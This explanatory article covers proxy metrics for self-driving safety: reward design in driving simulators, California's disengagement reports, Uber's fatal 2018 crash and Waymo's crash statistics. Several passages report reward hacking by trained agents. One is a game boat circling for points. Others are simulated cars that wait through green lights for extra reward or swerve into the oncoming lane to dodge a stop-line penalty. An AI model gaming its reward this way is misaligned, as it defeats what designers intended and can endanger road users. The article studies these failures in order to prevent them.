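The penalty factors lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the reward while the car is speeding, for example. A collision ends the drive and sets T to 1. The whole route is worth 100 points, so a crash halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49, far more than a parked car scores. The loss of the other 50 points discourages crashing, but only for a car that could otherwise have earned them.

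Their experiments also show that hints can keep a car from moving. The older Roach reward function gave points for being in the right position and facing the right way. When Jaeger and colleagues used four times as much data for each training update, the car didn't move on many routes because it still got those points. Its driving score fell from 34 to 2 out of 100. With CaRL's reward function, the same change raised the score from 21 to 38.

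### Loopholes in a boat race and at a green light

The best-known loophole comes from a computer game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes training software to play CoastRunners, a boat race in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The game does not directly reward progress, but OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

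The software found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players. The score had looked like a reasonable proxy because a person playing the game would normally try to finish the race.

OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, adding human ratings, or working out a sensible reward function from many similar games. It warned that with the last method, software trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving a real road as unimportant.

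Jaeger and colleagues found a loophole in driving similar to the one in the lagoon. Roach rewarded the car for travelling at the ideal speed, which is zero at a red light. Traffic lights in CARLA often have long reds and short greens, so the car sometimes learned to sit through the green and collect more points at the next red. In many training runs it later stopped doing this, but it still approached green lights more slowly than usual. CaRL closes this loophole by limiting the total to 100 points for the whole route, so waiting earns no extra points.

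### When hints are safe

DeepMind (2020) treats the targets in CoastRunners as shaping that changed the best strategy from racing to circling. One way to prevent this is to calculate every hint from a potential, a number that depends only on the current situation:

hint = γ × Φ(new situation) − Φ(old situation)

Φ is the potential, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later points count for less when it is below 1. With γ = 1, a boat that circles back to the same situation loses as many hint points as it gains, however many laps it does. Hints of this kind don't change which behaviour is best, a property called policy invariance. Knox and colleagues recommend using a method with this guarantee and defining the hints separately from the true reward.

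In the 30-kilometre example, suppose the true reward is 30 points for arriving and −10 for a crash, and the potential is the number of kilometres covered. The potential must return to zero when the drive ends, whether the car arrives or crashes. A car that crashes halfway then earns 15 points in hints, loses them when the potential returns to zero, and loses another 10 for the crash. Its total is −10, lower than the parked car's score of 0.

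The crash penalty is still too small. One completed trip earns 30 points and three crashes lose 30, so driving scores the same as staying parked when the car crashes three times in 75 kilometres, or once every 25. Safe hints preserve whichever behaviour the true reward function scores highest, even if its penalty is poorly chosen.

One way to choose the penalty is to value every outcome in money. Knox and colleagues note that US government agencies already put a value on preventing a death, and the Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million. If a kilometre of travel were worth $1, a reward function that counted only travel and deaths would rank driving above parking for any car that averaged more than 11.6 million kilometres per death.

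### Learning to drive by self-play

In self-play, many copies of the same software share the road and learn from what happens to all of them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple used this method in a simulator called Gigaflow. Their cars drove 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days on a single eight-processor machine, and the software learned without any recordings of human driving. It beat the best earlier systems on three benchmarks, including CARLA.

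Each car earns 1 point for each goal it reaches. A crash deducts between 0 and 3 points, plus 0.1 for every metre per second of speed. The simulator draws this penalty at random for each car and passes it to the software, so some cars drive cautiously and others take risks. Smaller terms reward staying in the lane and moving forward.

Two other projects show how much the rewards vary. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, used only three terms: 1 point for reaching the destination, −0.75 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the software on real roads. Their reward function resembles Gigaflow's. It gives 0.25 points for each waypoint and deducts up to 1 point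 for a crash, plus an amount that rises with speed.

The table applies Knox and colleagues' calculation to these reward functions and to CaRL. It assumes that crashes happen at 10 metres a second and end the drive, and it leaves out the smaller terms. For Gigaflow and Tartu, it uses the highest crash penalty, with four goals 200 metres apart and eight waypoints 50 metres apart.

| Reward function | Completed trip | Crash halfway | Parked | Driving and parking tie at one crash every |
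|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 100 | 49 | 0 | No tie: driving wins even if every trip crashes halfway |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 1 | −0.75 | 0 | 110 m |
| Gigaflow | 4 | −2 | 0 | 800 m |
| Tartu | 2 | −1 | 0 | 400 m |

All the rewards except CaRL's usually rank a parked car above one that crashes. However, Cornelisse and colleagues let a car continue after a collision, so one that crashes once and still arrives scores 0.25. In Gigaflow, about a third of the randomly drawn penalties are low enough for a crash halfway to score higher than parking, and in Tartu, half are. This is partly deliberate, because the designers wanted the cars to practise among reckless drivers.

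None of the four rewards comes close to human standards on risk. Goals in Gigaflow can be more than 200 metres apart, but even if they averaged 1 kilometre apart, the point at which driving scores the same as staying parked would rise only to one crash every 4 kilometres.

The reward functions differ in whether they encourage particular driving habits. Cornelisse and colleagues' reward function has no hints about how to drive, and CaRL's has very few. Gigaflow, Tartu and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) all reward lane-keeping. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) also penalizes cars for getting too close to a collision, even if they avoid it.

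### Three million kilometres between incidents

Despite its low crash penalty, the Gigaflow software averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents when Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set every car to drive cautiously. They counted any collision or departure from the road as an incident, which is stricter than counting only crashes reported to the police. But every car ran the same cautious software and received the other cars' positions directly instead of having to detect them with cameras. The result is therefore weak evidence that the software would be safer than people on a real road.

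The simulator result is better evidence about what the penalty does. In this simulator, a car could avoid crashes without giving up much progress, so even a small penalty was enough. The Tartu cars show the same pattern. Those with very low penalties for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the penalty above a quarter of the maximum made no further difference. Cars with less than a tenth of the maximum collision penalty were involved in 49 per cent of collisions, although only about a fifth of randomly chosen pairs would include such a car.

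A low crash penalty is more dangerous when a car has no safe way to drive. Suppose thick fog gives the car a 50% chance of crashing halfway through its trip. Under Gigaflow's strictest setting, driving scores an average of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1, still more than the car scores by staying parked. The long test did not include a choice like this.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found one conflict between progress and safety, at red lights. Gigaflow multiplies future rewards by 0.999 for each 0.3-second step of delay, so a car with 3 points still to earn loses about 0.1 by waiting 10 seconds and 0.54 by waiting a minute. If the penalty for running a red light is 0.5, the car gets a higher score if it waits at a 10-second light but runs a one-minute one. The researchers avoided the problem by limiting red lights to 10 seconds in training, and they report that the software also handled much longer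 ones in benchmarks.

### Red lights and stop lines in Tartu

The Tartu cars learned to exploit a loophole at red lights. Sisask and colleagues penalised a car for crossing a stop line while the light was red, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Some cars avoided the penalty by moving into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of the line. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA, and about 16 per cent were of this kind. Most of the others happened because the light changed after the car had crossed the line, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training simulator did not.

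Sisask and colleagues propose an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. This would close the loophole, but other failures came from rules the reward function left out. It had no term for giving way to pedestrians, and the cars stopped for only 39 per cent of those waiting at a crosswalk. When pedestrians were already crossing, 15 per cent of the cars drove across in front of them.

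The cars also got no reward for obeying stop lines, which the researchers treated as instructions to give way. In 63 test scenes, two cars approached a junction or roundabout on course to collide, one on the main road and one behind a stop line. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the scenes, and hiding the stop lines changed who gave way in only one scene. The cars had learned to avoid each other, but not to follow the rule that human drivers would expect them to follow.

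Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a car has given way, which makes it hard to penalise a car for failing to do so. They suggest adding some human driving data, as *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) does. In that work, cars that practised on 100 maps had an at-fault collision rate of 28.9 per cent in rule-based traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced the rate to 16.8 per cent, although adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8 per cent. Practising on 10,000 maps without human data reduced it to 3.2 per cent, but a low collision rate does not show that a car gives way when people expect it to.

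## Counting interventions: California's disengagement reports and Uber's test cars

Companies, like the cars in Tartu, adapt to the numbers used to judge them. In 2014, California began requiring companies testing self-driving cars to report how often a car or its driver had to switch off the self-driving mode. Journalists and investors treated the reports as a ranking. A company could improve its rank by testing on easier roads or, more dangerously, by having its drivers take over less often. In April 2026 the state adopted new rules that dropped the requirement.

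Uber also counted interventions while it tested cars in Arizona, where one of the cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018. Federal investigators attributed the crash mainly to a distracted safety driver and poor safety management at Uber. Much of what they found would not show up in a count of interventions, though they did not blame a metric for the crash.

### What companies had to report

A disengagement happens when the car, or the safety driver who sits ready to take over, switches off the self-driving mode. The old rule in the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, counted a disengagement in a car with a safety driver if it followed a failure of the technology or if safety required the driver to take control immediately. Switching the system off at the end of a shift did not count.

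Each year, companies reported the distance driven and the circumstances of each disengagement. The reports left out testing in simulation, on private roads and in other states, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). They also left out cars running under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service.

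Dividing the distance driven by the number of disengagements gives miles per disengagement. For 2019, Claims Journal (2020) listed 13,219 miles for Waymo, 12,221 for Cruise (backed by General Motors), about 1,700 for Zoox and 118 for Apple. The DMV warned people not to compare companies this way, but the public had no other standardised measure. *Waymo joins backlash against California self-driving data requirement* (Lincoln Daily News, 2020) reported that people often cited the data as evidence that Waymo was ahead. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) called the two companies "the leaders in the clubhouse", with 29,944.69 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 28,520.34 for Cruise.

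The counts were too small to support that much precision. Cruise's 2019 figure came from 68 disengagements, according to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*. If disengagements are independent, chance alone typically moves a count of 68 by about 8 (its square root), or 12 per cent. Waymo's lead over Cruise that year was only 8 per cent. Tesla reported no disengagements, but it reported only one 12-mile trip, which is too little to show much about its system's reliability.

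### A safer programme with a worse figure

Suppose two companies each test the same software for 100,000 miles on the same city streets, and in each test the software makes 20 mistakes that would cause a crash if the driver didn't take over. The first company tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy. They catch all 20 mistakes and take over another 80 times as a precaution. The second company tells its drivers to let the car try to handle situations itself. They catch 18 of the mistakes and never take over as a precaution.

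| | Cautious drivers | Lenient drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mistakes by the software | 20 | 20 |
| Mistakes the drivers catch | 20 | 18 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 80 | 0 |
| Disengagements | 100 | 18 |
| Miles per disengagement | 1,000 | 5,556 |
| Crashes | 0 | 2 |

The lenient programme has two crashes and a figure more than five times as good. In general,

miles per disengagement = D / (c × m + p)

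crashes = (1 − c) × m

where D is the distance, m the number of dangerous mistakes, c the share of them that drivers catch, and p the number of precautionary takeovers. Better supervision raises c, which prevents crashes but makes the published figure worse. The example assumes that a driver who misses a mistake does not take over at all.

Easier roads have a similar effect. If the lenient company moved to quiet suburbs where the same software made only 5 dangerous mistakes, its drivers would take control 4.5 times on average, and its figure would rise to about 22,000 miles without any improvement in the software.

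HackerNoon's *Why miles per disengagement misses the point as an autonomous vehicle success*, a first-hand account from Starsky Robotics, which was developing self-driving trucks, describes a status board that prominently displayed miles per disengagement. Managers had made it clear that investors cared about the number, and over a few weeks it went up. Then the chief technology officer rode along in the truck and found that it still had problems. The safety driver had stopped taking over when the truck drove badly, unless it threatened other traffic, and thought this helped the company. This kind of adversarial Goodhart effect can therefore occur without anyone setting out to cheat.

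### The companies' own criticisms

Waymo (2019) announced in February that its cars had gone 11,017 miles per disengagement in 2018, up from 5,595 the year before. It presented the increase as a sign that the cars were getting better at handling a wide variety of situations, but added that disengagements in new territory were "actually a good thing" because they exposed problems. A year later Waymo tweeted that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into what its system could do. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but Waymo was at the top of the ranking when it tweeted this, so it was not excusing a poor result.

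Kyle Vogt, a founder of Cruise, called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* gives two of his reasons: Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users or out of caution, and disengagement reports encouraged companies to test and give demonstrations in easier places.

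Chris Urmson, the chief executive of Aurora and former leader of Google's self-driving project, told Claims Journal that if people judge a company by its disengagement rate, a driver may hesitate to switch the system on at a difficult moment. In an earlier article, *The fuzzy numbers for tracking AV progress*, he argued that too few disengagements can mean that a car is not encountering enough situations it could learn from.

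The companies also had an interest in publishing less. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving vehicles, accepted some of these objections but thought that others "come across as disingenuous". The rules already required companies to explain what had triggered each disengagement, and McPherson believed their explanations were inadequate. Fuller explanations would have let readers distinguish takeovers made as a courtesy from near misses, but not detect takeovers that should have happened and didn't.

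### Koopman: measure the safety of the testing

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, thinks regulators were measuring the wrong thing. A transport department's job is to keep people safe on the road, and tracking which company is ahead does not help it do that. If the published number also gives companies a reason to test less safely, publishing it makes that job harder.

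Koopman describes a hypothetical test car that runs a red light late at night. The driver sees no cross traffic, knows that the company wants good numbers, and doesn't intervene. Companies could also lower their figures afterward. For example, a company might count a takeover near a pedestrian only if a simulation shows that the car would otherwise have hit someone. It would then report nothing if the car would have missed by an inch.

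Koopman recommended that California stop requiring the reports and encourage the industry to propose measures of road-testing safety. The follow-up, *Road Testing Safety Metrics (Metrics Episode 3)* (2020), argues that the important failures are the hazards the safety driver did not catch. In the example above, these are the lenient programme's two missed mistakes. Takeovers that never happened are hard to count, so Koopman starts with how a company runs its tests. The company should select and train its drivers well, check on a test track that they can handle surprises, and make sure that the system's off switch always works.

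A test track can also give a rough estimate of c. If drivers respond in time to 45 of 50 staged surprises, the estimate is 0.9. The value on public roads is probably lower, because drivers on a test track expect something to happen, unlike drivers in the seventh hour of a shift.

### When a rising figure does show progress

The best defence of miles per disengagement is that it can track one company's progress on fixed routes. If the roads, conditions and instructions to drivers stay the same, the software is the main thing that changes. Starsky rejects the metric as a public measure but says the company might still use it internally to compare software versions under similar conditions.

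Cruise's 2019 results are a reasonable example, since it did all its California testing in San Francisco. It had 43 disengagements in 328,285 miles in the first half of the year and 25 in 502,755 miles in the second. At a constant rate per mile, about 27 of the 68 disengagements would have come in the first half. A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance, but the counts alone can't show whether it came from changes in the software, the choice of streets within the city, or the drivers' willingness to take over.

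Precautionary takeovers can also hide progress. If the cautious programme halved its software's dangerous mistakes from 20 to 10 and its drivers still took over 80 times as a precaution, its figure would rise by only 11 per cent. In practice the drivers would probably take over less often as a precaution as the car improved, so the figure would rise faster.

Relaxed drivers are a problem too, because people pay less attention to a machine that seldom fails. A former Uber safety driver told CityLab (2018) that an hour or two could pass without a takeover, which made it tempting to look away from the road. If the lenient programme's drivers became bored and caught only half of the 20 mistakes, its miles per takeover would rise from 5,556 to 10,000, and its crashes from 2 to 10. Even on a fixed route, a developer therefore needs to measure drivers' attention as well as their takeovers.

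### California's 2026 rules

California consulted on new rules from April 2025, revised them twice, and adopted them on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department removed disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies instead report takeovers that follow a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. Precautionary takeovers no longer count, so cautious drivers do not make a company look worse.

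The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the other data that companies must report, including crashes, miles travelled, hard braking and immobilised cars. Companies must also test cars for 50,000 miles at each phase, or heavy trucks for 500,000, and prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. The DMV is phasing in some provisions. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a self-driving car appears to break a traffic law. According to Inside Global Tech, the company has 72 hours to respond.

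Hard braking also has weaknesses as a proxy. The DMV's February 2026 summary of the proposal defined it as braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, and slowing by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. This definition doesn't distinguish between braking for a child and braking for a shadow. A company could also reduce its count by limiting how hard its cars brake, as the engineer in the first section did. From 45 mph, a car braking at 4.9 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres more to stop than one braking at 7.

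### Uber's count of interventions

According to IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) tracked how many miles its cars drove between interventions, between interventions that avoided a "critical" situation, and between "bad experiences" such as harsh braking. During one week in March 2017, the cars averaged 0.67 miles between interventions and 2 miles between bad experiences on one loop in Tempe, Arizona.

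Business Insider, summarising a New York Times investigation, reported that Uber's cars later had difficulty meeting a goal of 13 miles per intervention. Waymo had reported over 5,500 miles per disengagement in California for 2017. Uber probably counted minor interventions that California's definition of a disengagement left out, in which case the comparison exaggerates the gap. An Uber spokesperson said that miles per intervention was not a measure of the overall safety of its testing.

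Ryan Kelley, a former safety driver, told CityLab that Uber set no mileage goals but that some managers pressed drivers to cover more distance and skip breaks. Uber replied that drivers could rest whenever they needed to. In autumn 2017 the company reduced the crew in each car from two people to one, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) repeats a report that some employees had raised safety concerns about the smaller crews. Uber said that the second person had only taken notes, and that a new tablet let one person do both jobs.

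### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running ATG's software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

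| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The system switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her |
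| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the system sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | The safety driver took the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Each time the system changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. ATG's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing like this.

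The driver grabbed the wheel late, which switched off the self-driving mode. Under California's definition, this would probably have counted as one disengagement, the same as a precautionary takeover on an empty street. Arizona did not require such reports.

The system recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip. If an attentive driver had taken over in time, a company could have argued that nothing malfunctioned and the takeover therefore also fell outside California's new definition. How much the new reports reveal will depend on whether the DMV treats a wrong prediction as a malfunction.

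### Why the car did not brake

ATG defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the system detected one, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the driver took over. ATG told investigators it did this because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The system did not warn the driver when the delay began.

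Once the second had passed, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. Braking could also build up no faster than 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking, longer than the 1.2 seconds left when it recognised the emergency.

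False alarms were a danger. A former safety driver told CityLab that the cars sometimes braked for steam rising from the road. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving ATG's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. NTSB does not give the reason for those crashes, but unnecessary braking could have contributed to some of them. NTSB accepted that a brief delay in braking might be technically reasonable, but found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

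ATG later removed the delay and raised the second limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which cuts the 1.4 seconds to 0.35. It reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever ATG's system was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the car's brake module could not prioritize commands if both systems sent them. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the crash, its braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly. Uber and Volvo solved both problems after the crash.

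### The cause the board named

The board determined that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road and the system, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Her account was streaming a television show at the time. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the phone 34 per cent of the time, including for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

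The board also found that ATG had contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. It traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transport department oversaw testing poorly.

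Counting interventions would not have exposed the driver's inattention, because the miles she spent looking at her phone usually passed without a takeover. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and ATG had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. ATG checked the recordings from the cars' driver-facing cameras infrequently, usually after someone reported a problem. Those checks still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in less than a year. Regular checks would have shown how often a driver was in no position to catch a mistake, which is close to the measure Koopman wanted.

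Some press accounts link the braking decisions to the smoothness of the ride. Matousek and Bort reported in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that employees and internal documents tied the decision to turn off emergency braking partly to a demonstration ride planned for Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. The blog post *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* describes a reported order to allow no more than one obvious mistake, such as unnecessary braking, per demonstration. In Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*, Khosrowshahi admits mistakes but disputes the outlet's account of the self-driving unit.

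The evidence does not fully support the blog post's title. Uber and Volvo gave investigators false alarms, radar interference and conflicting brake commands as their reasons, and the board's statement of probable cause does not mention a demonstration or a target for interventions. Unnecessary braking can cause crashes and makes the ride uncomfortable, and concern about either could have led ATG to delay the brakes.

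## Waymo's crash record and the school buses: measuring the outcome itself

Crashes measure safety much more directly than interventions do, and Waymo has now driven enough miles to measure its crash rate. Through June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo, they had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury.

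The reduction in injuries is large enough that it would remain even if Waymo calculated it very differently, and an independent study of an earlier period found nearly the same figure. Deaths are so rare that it is still unclear whether the cars cause fewer of them. Crash counts also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. For example, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, and most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo had installed a fix on every affected car.

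### The counts behind the percentages

Waymo publishes percentages and differences, which are enough to work out the approximate number of crashes.

| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

These figures include every crash regardless of who was at fault, and injuries to anyone involved.

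A count of 3 could easily have been 1 or 6 by chance. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction in serious crashes between about 85 and 99 per cent. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three of the unknown crashes later turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 90 per cent.

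The cars do best at junctions, where they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. They do much less well in rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo's summary does not show how often the robotaxi was the vehicle hit from behind. If it was in most cases, Waymo can prevent only some of these crashes, for example by reducing unnecessary braking.

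### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human benchmark is an estimate of how often human drivers would crash over the same distance in the same places. Waymo starts with state records of crashes reported to the police and official estimates of how far people drive. It uses only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, on the kinds of road its cars use, and leaves out freeways. For injuries, the basic calculation is

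injury benchmark = vehicles in police-reported injury crashes / (0.68 × miles driven)

The formula counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that collides with someone else's car after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, yet it would look twice as bad next to a benchmark of one crash per 200 miles. US crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes instead would cut the benchmark crash rate almost in half.

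The 0.68 corrects for crashes that nobody reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury, so comparing its count with uncorrected police records would be unfair. Dividing by 0.68, the estimated share of injury crashes that are reported, raises the human benchmark from about 2.56 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles to 3.77. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 74 per cent below the uncorrected benchmark and 82 per cent below the corrected one.

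The 32 per cent is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the share may differ between cities. Waymo does not correct the serious-injury or airbag figures in this way, because it has no estimate of how many airbag crashes go unreported. Those comparisons may therefore understate its advantage.

Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive within each city. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20 per cent of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi company does 75 per cent of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2, or 5. If the company's own rate is 1, that is 80 per cent below the adjusted benchmark, compared with 64 per cent below the unadjusted one.

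San Francisco affects the overall result most. It accounts for only 30 per cent of Waymo's miles but about 54 per cent of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, because its adjusted benchmark is 6.71, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. The table shows how the result would change if the San Francisco benchmark were twice what it should be, or if the correction for unreported crashes were unnecessary.

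| Calculation | Human benchmark per million miles | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 82% |
| San Francisco benchmark halved | 2.75 | 76% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| Both changes | 1.87 | 64% |

Both changes together are harsher than the evidence justifies, but even with them, Waymo's cars would have about a third as many injury crashes as human drivers.

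The 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes applies only to surface streets, though someone who saw only the figure might assume it included freeways. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a useful comparison. In a separate 2026 recall of 3,871 vehicles, NHTSA warned that the software might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy.

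### Objections to the comparison

Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car, because police records don't list vehicles that weren't hit, so the human benchmark leaves them out too. The comparison is fair if robotaxis and human drivers are equally likely to cause crashes without being hit themselves. But a robotaxi that stops in an odd place might make two other cars collide, and if robotaxis do this more often than people, the comparison makes them look safer than they are. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) cites a local television investigation that found at least one such crash, in Chandler, Arizona, but one example cannot show how common they are.

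The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. This makes it the right comparison for asking whether replacing today's drivers with robotaxis would reduce injuries. It doesn't show whether a robotaxi is safer than a sober, attentive driver, which a careful passenger might want to know. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in its simulations, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for real drivers like this because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

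Waymo's cars are newer than average, but that explains little of its advantage. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury than human drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than people driving the newest cars.

A robotaxi is also sometimes empty, so a crash can injure fewer people. The airbag figures are a useful check because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in those crashes is also 82 per cent. Time of day is harder to account for. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the official mileage estimates are annual averages, so Waymo can't match them to the hours its cars drive.

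According to Quartz, critics want more independent evaluations because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo publishes the mileage, the report number of each crash and the data behind the area adjustment, so others can check its calculations. Waymo (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan, a researcher at the University of Michigan's transport institute, who says the consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions.

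### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, reported its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Researchers started with the crash reports that self-driving companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and events in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash took place.

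They then kept only the self-driving crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, instead of raising the human figure to include unreported crashes. For example, they included any crash in which an airbag deployed, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left. Of the 736 remaining crashes, 22 per cent met this standard. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles.

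Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower than human drivers' for all such crashes, and 81 per cent lower for those with injuries. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own estimate of 82 per cent, although the two teams corrected for unreported crashes in opposite ways. The correction alone is therefore unlikely to have produced Waymo's result.

The results for individual cities agree less well. IIHS found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles and 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, but 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco, but that is for injuries only, over a longer period. IIHS's summary also doesn't mention adjusting for where in each city the cars drove. That adjustment could matter a great deal in San Francisco if Waymo's cars spend more time than other cars on the city's most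 dangerous streets.

The study's method was independent, but Waymo supplied both the crash reports and the mileage. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for them. IIHS president David Harkey accepted that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but said the current system for collecting data "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

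### Why deaths need so many miles

The fleet in the first section needed about three million kilometres without an injury to match a careful driver, and the same reasoning applies to deaths. If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile and deaths are independent, the probability that it drives n miles without one is

P(no deaths) = e^(−r × n)

This falls to 5 per cent when r × n is about 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate after n miles without a death is 3/n. US roads have recently had roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower.

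Even a fleet with half the death rate of human drivers would probably fail this test. It would average 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles and have only a 22 per cent chance of none.

Waymo has passed 250 million miles, but not without a death. Its cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by June 2026:

- On 19 January 2025 a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo car, and one person died. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* calls it the first fatal collision involving a car with no human driver.
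- On 14 September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo car that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then struck and killed the motorcyclist and drove away, as Boing Boing reported.

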